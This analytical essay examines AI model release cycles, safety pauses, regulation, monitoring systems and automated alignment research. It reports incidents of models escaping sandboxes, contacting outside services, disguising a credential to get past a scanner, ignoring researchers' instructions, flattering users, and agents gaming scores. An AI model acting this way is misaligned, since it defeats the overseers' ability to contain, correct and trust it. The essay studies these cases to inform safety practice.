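OpenAI's second pause began after 20 September, when a model in training exploited a faulty network setting and contacted an outside chatbot. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the company's monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. When training resumed on 1 October, the models had no internet connection. Faster detection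 would barely have shortened the pause, because human review had begun so soon after the breach.

Also in September, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model, because it overstepped what users had authorised. The two pauses, by contrast, concerned how to train models safely. GPT-6.2 Astra came out nearly two months later, but much of that time presumably went on improving and retesting the model, so the gap is a poor measure of how long OpenAI takes to decide. The case does show that the company will hold back a valuable product because of its behaviour. How bad the behaviour has to be is hard to tell from one example without the test results.

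OpenAI says that it lost ground to competitors by pausing, and that it could not know whether they applied comparable standards. Around the start of December, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed common rules under which developers would have to prove their safeguards were adequate whenever a model was about to pass a set level of capability. They suggested basing the levels partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next words of a text.

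This would give every company the same trigger for a review. But InfoCom reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's published figures, because those come from the company's internal code. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

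### What the law adds before a release

Most AI laws require developers to publish or report information but don't make them wait to release a model. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires a developer to publish a report on a new frontier model by the time it releases the model. No state agency has to approve the release. In the European Union, a company must notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model meets the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk, but it does not need permission to release the model. Companies that have signed the accompanying code of practice also send the Commission a detailed safety report by the release date, or in some cases up to 15 business days later. The Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model after its release.

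New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and to report serious incidents within 72 hours. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed the ban.

A duty to wait can still arise indirectly. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it uses to meet the Californian and European requirements, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels until it has added enough protection. The harms covered start at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, far below the Preparedness Framework's definition of severe harm. Californian law requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so OpenAI could face a penalty for breaking its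 promise, although it also decides what level of risk is acceptable.

OpenAI commits to writing down why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what could make that reasoning fail. This record could be very useful after a release, because staff who see one of those conditions occur already have an agreed reason to reopen the decision.

In the United States, less public processes have caused the firmest delays. OpenAI and Anthropic both go through a voluntary federal review whose details the government has not released, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The government also reportedly controlled access to GPT-5.6, and export controls interrupted access to Mythos 5. A review with no published criteria or timetable is much harder for a company to plan around than a 15-day reporting deadline.

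### Stopping automatically and approving in advance

OpenAI now uses a system called Control Room to authorize and stop model runs during research, much as web companies routinely let software roll back a faulty release without human approval. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, every research task has an identifier, and the software running the model requests permission from Control Room before generating an answer. Tasks in which the model acts as an agent need an approved safety case. A second model monitors frontier models in training and can trigger a stop, which takes effect within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, it blocks all requests until it is working again.

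Under a similar rule for staff, OpenAI expects them to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a serious security breach is false. When the company replayed the Hugging Face attack with its new monitoring, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they had reached Hugging Face's systems. Because this test used a known incident, it probably overstates the system's performance. According to Help Net Security, the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the models it watches.

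These systems automate stopping, which is much easier to justify than automatically expanding access. A false alarm wastes some computing time and inconveniences a few researchers, but if software wrongly gives a model to 50 million more people, the harm may be impossible to undo.

US rules for medical AI let a developer get some changes approved in advance. Congress authorised this in 2022. When a company applies to sell a device, it can include a "predetermined change control plan", which has three parts. The first describes the changes the company expects to make. The second sets out how it will collect data, retrain the software and test the result, including the scores each new version must reach. In the third, the company assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, both separately and together. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application.

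Suppose a company makes software that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans. It expects hospitals to buy new scanners and plans to retrain the software on images from those scanners. In its application to the FDA, it specifies a test set and states that the new version must find at least as many strokes as the old one, with no more false alarms. Only a version that passes can go to hospitals, but it can go straight away. The FDA still has to review the plan carefully, but one review covers a whole series of updates. If the company wants the software to look for tumours as well, it has to apply again.

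AI developers already have a loose version of this arrangement. An existing Safeguards Report at OpenAI, or Risk Report at Anthropic, can cover later models that would not change its findings much. But the company decides whether the old report still applies after building each model. Under the FDA's approach, it would have to commit to the tests and passing scores before building the model, which leaves less room for wishful thinking when it decides whether to release.

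A general chatbot is harder to fit into such a plan than a stroke detector, because it does thousands of things and there is no agreed standard for judging many of its answers. Anthropic's two sentences about word limits would have looked ideal for advance approval, and they passed weeks of tests. Advance approval suits narrow changes with clear measures of success, such as retraining a filter that blocks requests about weapons. A company could set in advance the share of dangerous requests the filter must stop and the share of harmless ones it may block by mistake.

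Any plan should also have an expiry date or a limit on the number of changes, because individually approved updates could cause problems in combination, as the changes in GPT-4o's April 2025 update did.

### What a person adds

Tests alone can't settle some release decisions. OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce more sexual content but fewer harmful replies on mental health. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much each kind of harm matters, and somebody has to choose those weights before software can apply them. A person can also act on a worry that nobody has yet turned into a test, such as a tester's feeling that a model is slightly off.

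Someone also has to be accountable for the decision. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the company had a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety", according to ITPro. He counted the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. No court has tested these claims yet. But if OpenAI could say only that its software had approved a release, it would be harder to establish who had accepted the risk and what they knew.

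A person can have all the necessary information and still approve a bad release, as happened with GPT-4o. Commercial pressure has not eased since then, and both OpenAI and Anthropic were heading for stock market listings in the summer of 2026. People also tire of approving things, and a manager who has seen 20 harmless updates pass every test is unlikely to look closely at the next one, so her approval adds delay but very little safety.

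It therefore makes sense to let software stop releases, to approve narrow and well-measured changes in advance, and to save people's attention for new models and for changes in how a model treats its users. For those decisions, it matters more whether the reviewer can say no without risking their position than whether a human is involved. OpenAI's leaders can dismiss their advisers at will. Employees can already ask for a summary of the advisers' recommendation. The company could also publish that summary whenever the chief executive overrules the recommendation, which would take almost no time and would make him explain his decision.

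## How far the release cycle limits safety research

How much the release cycle slows safety research depends on how often researchers need a release to find out whether a fix works. They can answer many safety questions without one, and a release would be a very bad way to answer a few of them.

### Which questions need a release

Researchers can settle some questions without releasing a model. They can check whether a monitor catches a known attack, or train a model to stop one behavior and measure whether it has stopped. With more computing power, they can get this kind of evidence sooner.

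Other questions, such as how often a chatbot will invent search results for ordinary users, depend on what people ask it. Researchers can estimate the rate of common failures fairly well by replaying past conversations on the new model, as long as people use it much as they used the old one.

Some failures take weeks of use to develop, as attachment to warm chatbots did in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. Others appear only when people react to the model, as fraudsters do when they change their requests after a refusal, or when the model reaches systems the company does not control. OpenAI saw a failure of this last kind while testing its long-running model on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its researchers told the model to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal chat, but the contest's instructions said to submit them on GitHub,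 a public site for sharing code. The model followed the contest's instructions, spent an hour finding a hole in the sandbox meant to contain it, and published its entry. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-breaking entries credited it, including one from Anthropic's Opus 4.7. The leak did no obvious harm, but rolling back the model could not have undone it.

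Nobody should wait for evidence of the worst failures from real use, because the first clear proof that a model could help someone start an epidemic might come only after someone had started one. Researchers have to rely instead on tests, on safeguards and on milder incidents that expose the same weakness. A faster release cycle does not help with this, and it could leave less time for the tests.

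One fault can raise several of these questions. Researchers can find out offline whether GPT-4o flatters the user in a given conversation, but they need real requests to learn how often it does so. It takes them months to learn whether prolonged flattery changes how people treat their families.

### A 42-day cycle

Suppose a safety team repeats the same cycle for each repair. It spends 20 days on research, five on evaluation, three on approval and seven on gradually increasing the new version's traffic, then watches it at full traffic for another seven. After 42 days, the team knows whether the repair worked and starts on the next one. These figures are invented but plausible.

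Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company is already delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems. If AI systems made research and evaluation ten times faster, those 25 days would shrink to 2.5. The other 17 days would not change, so the cycle would take 19.5 days and the team would learn 2.2 times as fast. Even if research and evaluation took no time, the cycle would take 17 days and the team would learn only 2.5 times as fast.

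Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. If a share *f* of the work becomes *S* times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*S*)

Here *f* is 25/42, or about 0.6. The gain cannot exceed 1/(1 − *f*), however large *S* becomes. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies Amdahl's law to science as a whole. He counts expensive equipment and safety certification among the bottlenecks, and argues that even very powerful AI would relieve only some of them. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* uses the same argument against a well-known forecast of rapid progress through automated AI research.

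At first, approval takes only three days of a 42-day cycle, and abolishing it would make the team 8% faster. Once research is ten times faster, abolishing approval would make the team 18% faster. A committee that nobody minds today could then become a real nuisance, but even without it, the ramp and the observation period would take 14 of the remaining 16.5 days.

The limit from Amdahl's law is too pessimistic because it holds only if the team needs as much of each kind of work as before. When research becomes faster, a team can do more of it to replace some of the slow steps. For example, it might replay ten times as many conversations before release and then feel safe cutting the ramp from seven days to two. The cycle would then take 14.5 days, a speedup of 2.9 times, which is above the limit.

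How far a team can go in this direction depends on the research question. The table uses the same invented figures. Staff use needs approval but not a gradual rollout.

| What settles the question | Cycle now | With research and evaluation ten times faster | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline tests or a replay | 25 days | 2.5 days | 10 times |
| A week of staff use | 35 days | 12.5 days | 2.8 times |
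| A week at full traffic | 42 days | 19.5 days | 2.2 times |
| Four weeks at full traffic | 63 days | 40.5 days | 1.6 times |

Automation could therefore change which problems researchers choose. If a company judges its safety team by the number of problems it solves, the team will be tempted to work only on those it can solve offline. Research on emotional dependence would remain almost as slow as it is today.

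### More candidates, the same wait

Speed here can mean latency, the time a team waits for the result of one candidate, or throughput, the number of candidates it gets through in a year. In the example, latency is 42 days, so a team that works on one candidate at a time gets through eight or nine a year.

If only one candidate model can be live at a time, and each needs 14 days for gradual rollout and observation, at most 26 a year can complete the process. A developer can raise that number by starting the next candidate before the last one is finished.

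The company tests 26 candidates a year, but researchers can build one correction on the results of another only once every 42 days. Suppose the team starts candidates A, B, C and D at intervals of 14 days. The full results for A arrive on day 42. Researchers began work on B on day 14 and on C on day 28, so they planned both without knowing how A would turn out. D is the first candidate they can plan using A's full results.

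Many repairs need such a chain. Suppose the first repair to the assistant that forgot the nut allergy works, but the assistant then mentions the allergy in every reply, even one about tyre pressure. A second repair stops this, but the assistant then forgets the allergy whenever the user asks for a shopping list. Nobody could have planned the second repair properly before seeing what the first one did. Three rounds of repair take 126 days, or 58.5 with faster research.

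Running several test arms side by side does not shorten this. An A/B test could give five different repairs to five groups of users and show within one cycle which worked best. That is very useful for choosing between ideas the team already has, but it does not help with the tyre-pressure problem, which nobody knew about when the test began. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* makes a related point about research in general. A shortage of research effort has usually held technology back more than the difficulty of dividing up the work, but this could change if automation makes research effort plentiful.

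Faster research also produces more candidates than a team can try in live use. A team that needs two and a half days for each candidate could produce 146 a year, but at most 26 of them could have two weeks each in live use. The team would have to eliminate the other 120 with offline tests. Any gap in those tests would then do more damage, because the tests determine which candidates reach users. OpenAI chose among many versions of GPT-4o in this way in April 2025, without a test for sycophancy.

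### How often new models come out

OpenAI's main models have come out less often than the 42-day cycle would allow.

| Release | Date |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Late March 2025 |
| GPT-4o update, soon withdrawn | 24 April 2025 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 |
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 | Between August 2025 and March 2026 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 | By July 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 |

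In the 392 days after GPT-5, OpenAI released six successors, ending with Astra, an average of one every 65 days. This count leaves out specialised models and the many smaller changes to prompts and settings, which can come much faster. Anthropic made its three troublesome changes to Claude Code within 43 days.

A researcher who discovers a fault a week after a release may have to wait about two months for the next main model if the repair needs new training. But the dates also suggest that releases can come too fast for the research. OpenAI's researchers were still checking their forecasts for GPT-5.4 in the month that GPT-5.5's system card came out, and by the time they could check their forecasts for GPT-5.5, the simulation had changed too much. More frequent releases would have given the team more models to study but even less time to study each one.

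A faster release cycle would also have caused more faults. According to Google's engineers, new software and changed settings trigger most incidents in the company's services. Faster releases get repairs to users sooner, but some of those repairs only fix faults that an earlier release introduced.

### Research that did not wait for a release

A shortage of researchers, rather than the release cycle, may be limiting safety research today. Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe this shortage in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, where they say they have far more promising ideas than people to pursue them. If that is typical, automation could bring large gains long before the release cycle becomes the limit.

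The best evidence for this comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). The researchers had AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small open models. These included deception, sycophancy, reward hacking and giving in to jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to answer forbidden requests.

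For each failure, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. Another AI system read the code and rejected any method that copied a stronger model's answers or used test data. Each approved method had about 30 minutes to train the model on a single chip. A separate program then scored the trained model on three to five public benchmarks and shared the score with all the agents.

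Chen and colleagues made the scoring hard to cheat. The agents never saw the test questions. The score was a geometric mean, so a method got zero if it left even one benchmark unimproved. The program also disqualified any method that made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions. For each failure, the researchers kept one benchmark secret from the agents.

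In all ten cases, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. Selected methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They also reduced bad behaviour in almost every comparison using Petri, which tests models in invented scenarios. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the failure.

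The researchers also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods, giving each up to eight hours. On the seven failures these people worked on, the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison was unequal because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150 attempts. A slow release cycle prevents anyone who depends on it from using the quick trial and error that helped the agents.

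No step in the main experiment needed a release. The agents did the invented cycle's 25 days of research and evaluation in two days and did not need its other 17 days.

Chen and colleagues then ran a test closer to Anthropic's real work. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model, before it had received most of its usual alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet tried more than 50 solutions, and the best closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. This is impressive, but Sonnet was trying to raise the Petri score, so the result is weaker evidence about behavior in unfamiliar situations than the results on the hidden benchmarks.

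### What the agents could not find out

Someone had to name each of the ten failures and write good tests for it before the agents could start. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the agents have no target for failures too new or too rare to have a benchmark. Good tests also mattered during the experiment, since agents given only one benchmark did not find repairs that worked on others. Calculator hacking would have been a reasonable task for the agents only after OpenAI had noticed it.

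Real use can supply the first few examples of a new failure. Chen and colleagues suggest building a system that would automatically turn these examples into a realistic test. Researchers would then still depend on releases, or on a good replay, to discover a failure, but they would depend on them much less to repair it.

Some tests are slow even offline. The agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took about half an hour to train. But if a failure appears only when a model works alone for several days, each trial of a repair takes several days, and a rare failure needs many trials. Chen and colleagues expect that alignment could therefore improve more slowly than capability.

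The researchers did not test whether the repairs would survive extensive further training on other tasks, and no users tried the repaired models. A repaired model can do well on every benchmark and still irritate users so much that they switch to a worse one.

Research that AI agents do so quickly may also not be reliable. The monitors detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Aleksandr Bowkis and three colleagues, describes a risk that would be harder to detect. Even if no agent cheats, the research may contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, leaving everyone confident in an unsafe model. Chen and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing failures that have clear tests. Real use would expose some of the remaining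 errors, but only those with visible effects.

### What more staff use would add

A large company can learn a lot without releasing a model to the public. In its staff trial, OpenAI found a new failure, then developed and tested a repair. Agents can also run thousands of tasks inside a company at once. Williams and colleagues had about 120,000 staff coding sessions to study. If a failure never appears in that many independent sessions, it probably affects fewer than one session in 40,000.

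That is good enough for many everyday faults. But if a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, replaying a million would have only about a 10% chance of including a single case. Adding another thousand programmers also wouldn't make the staff more representative of the public.

A company can study slow harms without delaying each release. It could recruit volunteers to use an early version of the next model for four weeks while engineers finish developing it. The study would take just as long, but much of it would overlap with the 20 days of research. The finished model may behave differently from the early version, though, so the company would need to compare the two before relying on the results, and might sometimes have to repeat the study.

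### Whether capabilities face the same limit

Safety research could at least keep pace with the models if slow feedback held back everything equally. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that developers also need real-world use to make their models more capable. For most jobs, he says, training data contain plenty of writing about the work but no record of anyone doing it. Simulation cannot supply the missing data, because nobody knows in advance how customers, voters or opponents will react. A company that improved its models only against its own tests would get models that were good at those tests, but not necessarily at the work itself. Reed cites a popular programming benchmark on which the software's maintainers would have rejected almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accepted.

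Reed makes an exception for programming, where the text is the work itself. This exception is awkward because programming is a large part of AI research. He also tells readers to make a large allowance for wishful thinking.

*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts that most areas of capability research will become ten times faster before safety research does, mainly because capability research has clearer feedback. Its author spent about a week on the question and asks readers to take the conclusions lightly. Still, the forecast fits the invented cycle. Automation makes a capability team ten times faster if it can settle its questions offline, but a team studying four weeks of public use becomes only 1.6 times faster, so it falls further behind.

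### The case for learning by release

OpenAI calls its approach iterative deployment. It releases a model, learns from how people use it and applies the lessons to the next one. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company once expected artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at most tasks, to arrive in a sudden jump. On that view, developers could learn little about it from earlier models, and could practise only by treating each model with more caution than its abilities seemed to justify. OpenAI now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, so it believes the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one.

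OpenAI also believes that gradual releases help society adapt. Its older statement *Our approach to AI safety* argued that people must have time to adjust to more capable AI and a significant say in how it develops. This benefit does not depend on how fast researchers learn, and if anything it is a reason to release models more slowly.

OpenAI accepts that a model's risks may one day outweigh its benefits. It says it might then test the model in secure settings, limit it to trusted users or release only the model's outputs. It also calls lessons from earlier models useful but not definitive.

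*OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, liked most of the post but criticized its account of GPT-2. The post attributed OpenAI's caution in 2019 to the old belief in a sudden jump. Brundage, who had been closely involved in the decision, replied that the belief had nothing to do with it, and that OpenAI had released GPT-2 in steps and shared what it learned at each one, as it now recommended. The paper he wrote with Solaiman and others at the time supports him.

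Brundage was more worried about the burden of proof. He thought the post treated concerns as alarmist unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and that the company would otherwise "just keep shipping". This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on evidence from real use, because a company that will not hold a model back until it sees harm, and can see harm only after release, will release every dangerous model at least once. OpenAI does not always work this way, and has since withheld GPT-6.1 Astra before the public had used it.

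Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a company releases models very often and changes little each time. He doubted that OpenAI's successive systems would be so similar. GPT-6 Astra, which brought critical cyber capabilities, was a large change, so lessons about its predecessor's mistakes may have been a poor guide to the mistakes Astra would make.

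Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit focused on AI risks, called the approach "reckless experimenting on the public". This criticism is fairest when a company gives a new version to people who have not agreed to test it. It is much weaker for opt-in trials, or for careful canary releases of a change the company already has good reason to think is safe.

### When trial and error fails

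In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, John Wentworth argues that trying something and repairing it works only if people can see what went wrong. He imagines a software executive who pays programmers to reduce error messages. The programmers make the program fail silently, so the executive sees fewer errors while customers have as much trouble as before. Wentworth thinks training a model on human approval similarly removes some faults but rewards the model for faults that people overlook. The GPT-4o update, which users liked in the test, is a mild example of this.

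Other problems stay hidden because nobody thinks to look for them or because they take too long to appear. No laboratory test could have revealed the damage from leaded petrol, which emerged only after decades of use by millions of people. A company that watches each model for 14 days and replaces it two months later would miss a harm like that and could easily repeat it in the next model.

In the discussion below the essay, Wentworth adds that companies repair visible faults anyway, because customers complain and engineers file bug reports. He therefore wants safety researchers to focus on the faults that this ordinary process cannot find. Some cases from spring 2026 suggest that he overestimates this process, since users complained about Claude Code for weeks before Anthropic found the cause.

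An irreversible failure also limits the number of attempts. A team with a 42-day cycle completes eight rounds in a year. If a problem takes nine rounds to solve, and after a year the models are powerful enough for the next mistake to be catastrophic, the team won't solve the problem in time, even though it learned something from every round.

Beren (2022), in *Creating worlds where iterative alignment succeeds*, replies that working without trial and error is worse, because small errors creep into any long chain of reasoning and nobody can correct them without evidence from the world. He would rather find ways to make trial and error possible. One of Wentworth's critics in the discussion argues that success is a matter of degree, since a training method can hide some faults and still remove enough others to be worth using.

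*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* takes a position between the two. It describes a hypothetical, extremely careful project with an AI of roughly human ability that people have trained to accept correction. The AI thinks in words that people can read, and a large staff tries to catch it misbehaving. The author considers such a project reckless and likely to fail, but sees no reason why it must. His rough, intuitive guesses are a 25% chance of disaster from a sudden jump in ability, 50% from deception and 70% from confusion about what the AI should want. If the three dangers are independent, multiplying the chances of avoiding each gives about an 11% chance of success.

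Wentworth answers that training rewards the AI for sounding as if it has honestly searched its own mind for faults, which may be easier than actually searching. Observers then mistake their measurements of how honest it sounds for measurements of its honesty.

One incident from OpenAI's staff trial fits both sides of this argument. A scanner detected an access credential and blocked the long-running model. The model then split the credential in two, disguised the pieces and rejoined them while the program was running, so the scanner did not detect it. OpenAI could learn from this because the model had written, in its reasoning and in its comments to the user, that it was trying to get past the scanner. If it had not, the engineers might not have known there was a problem to fix.
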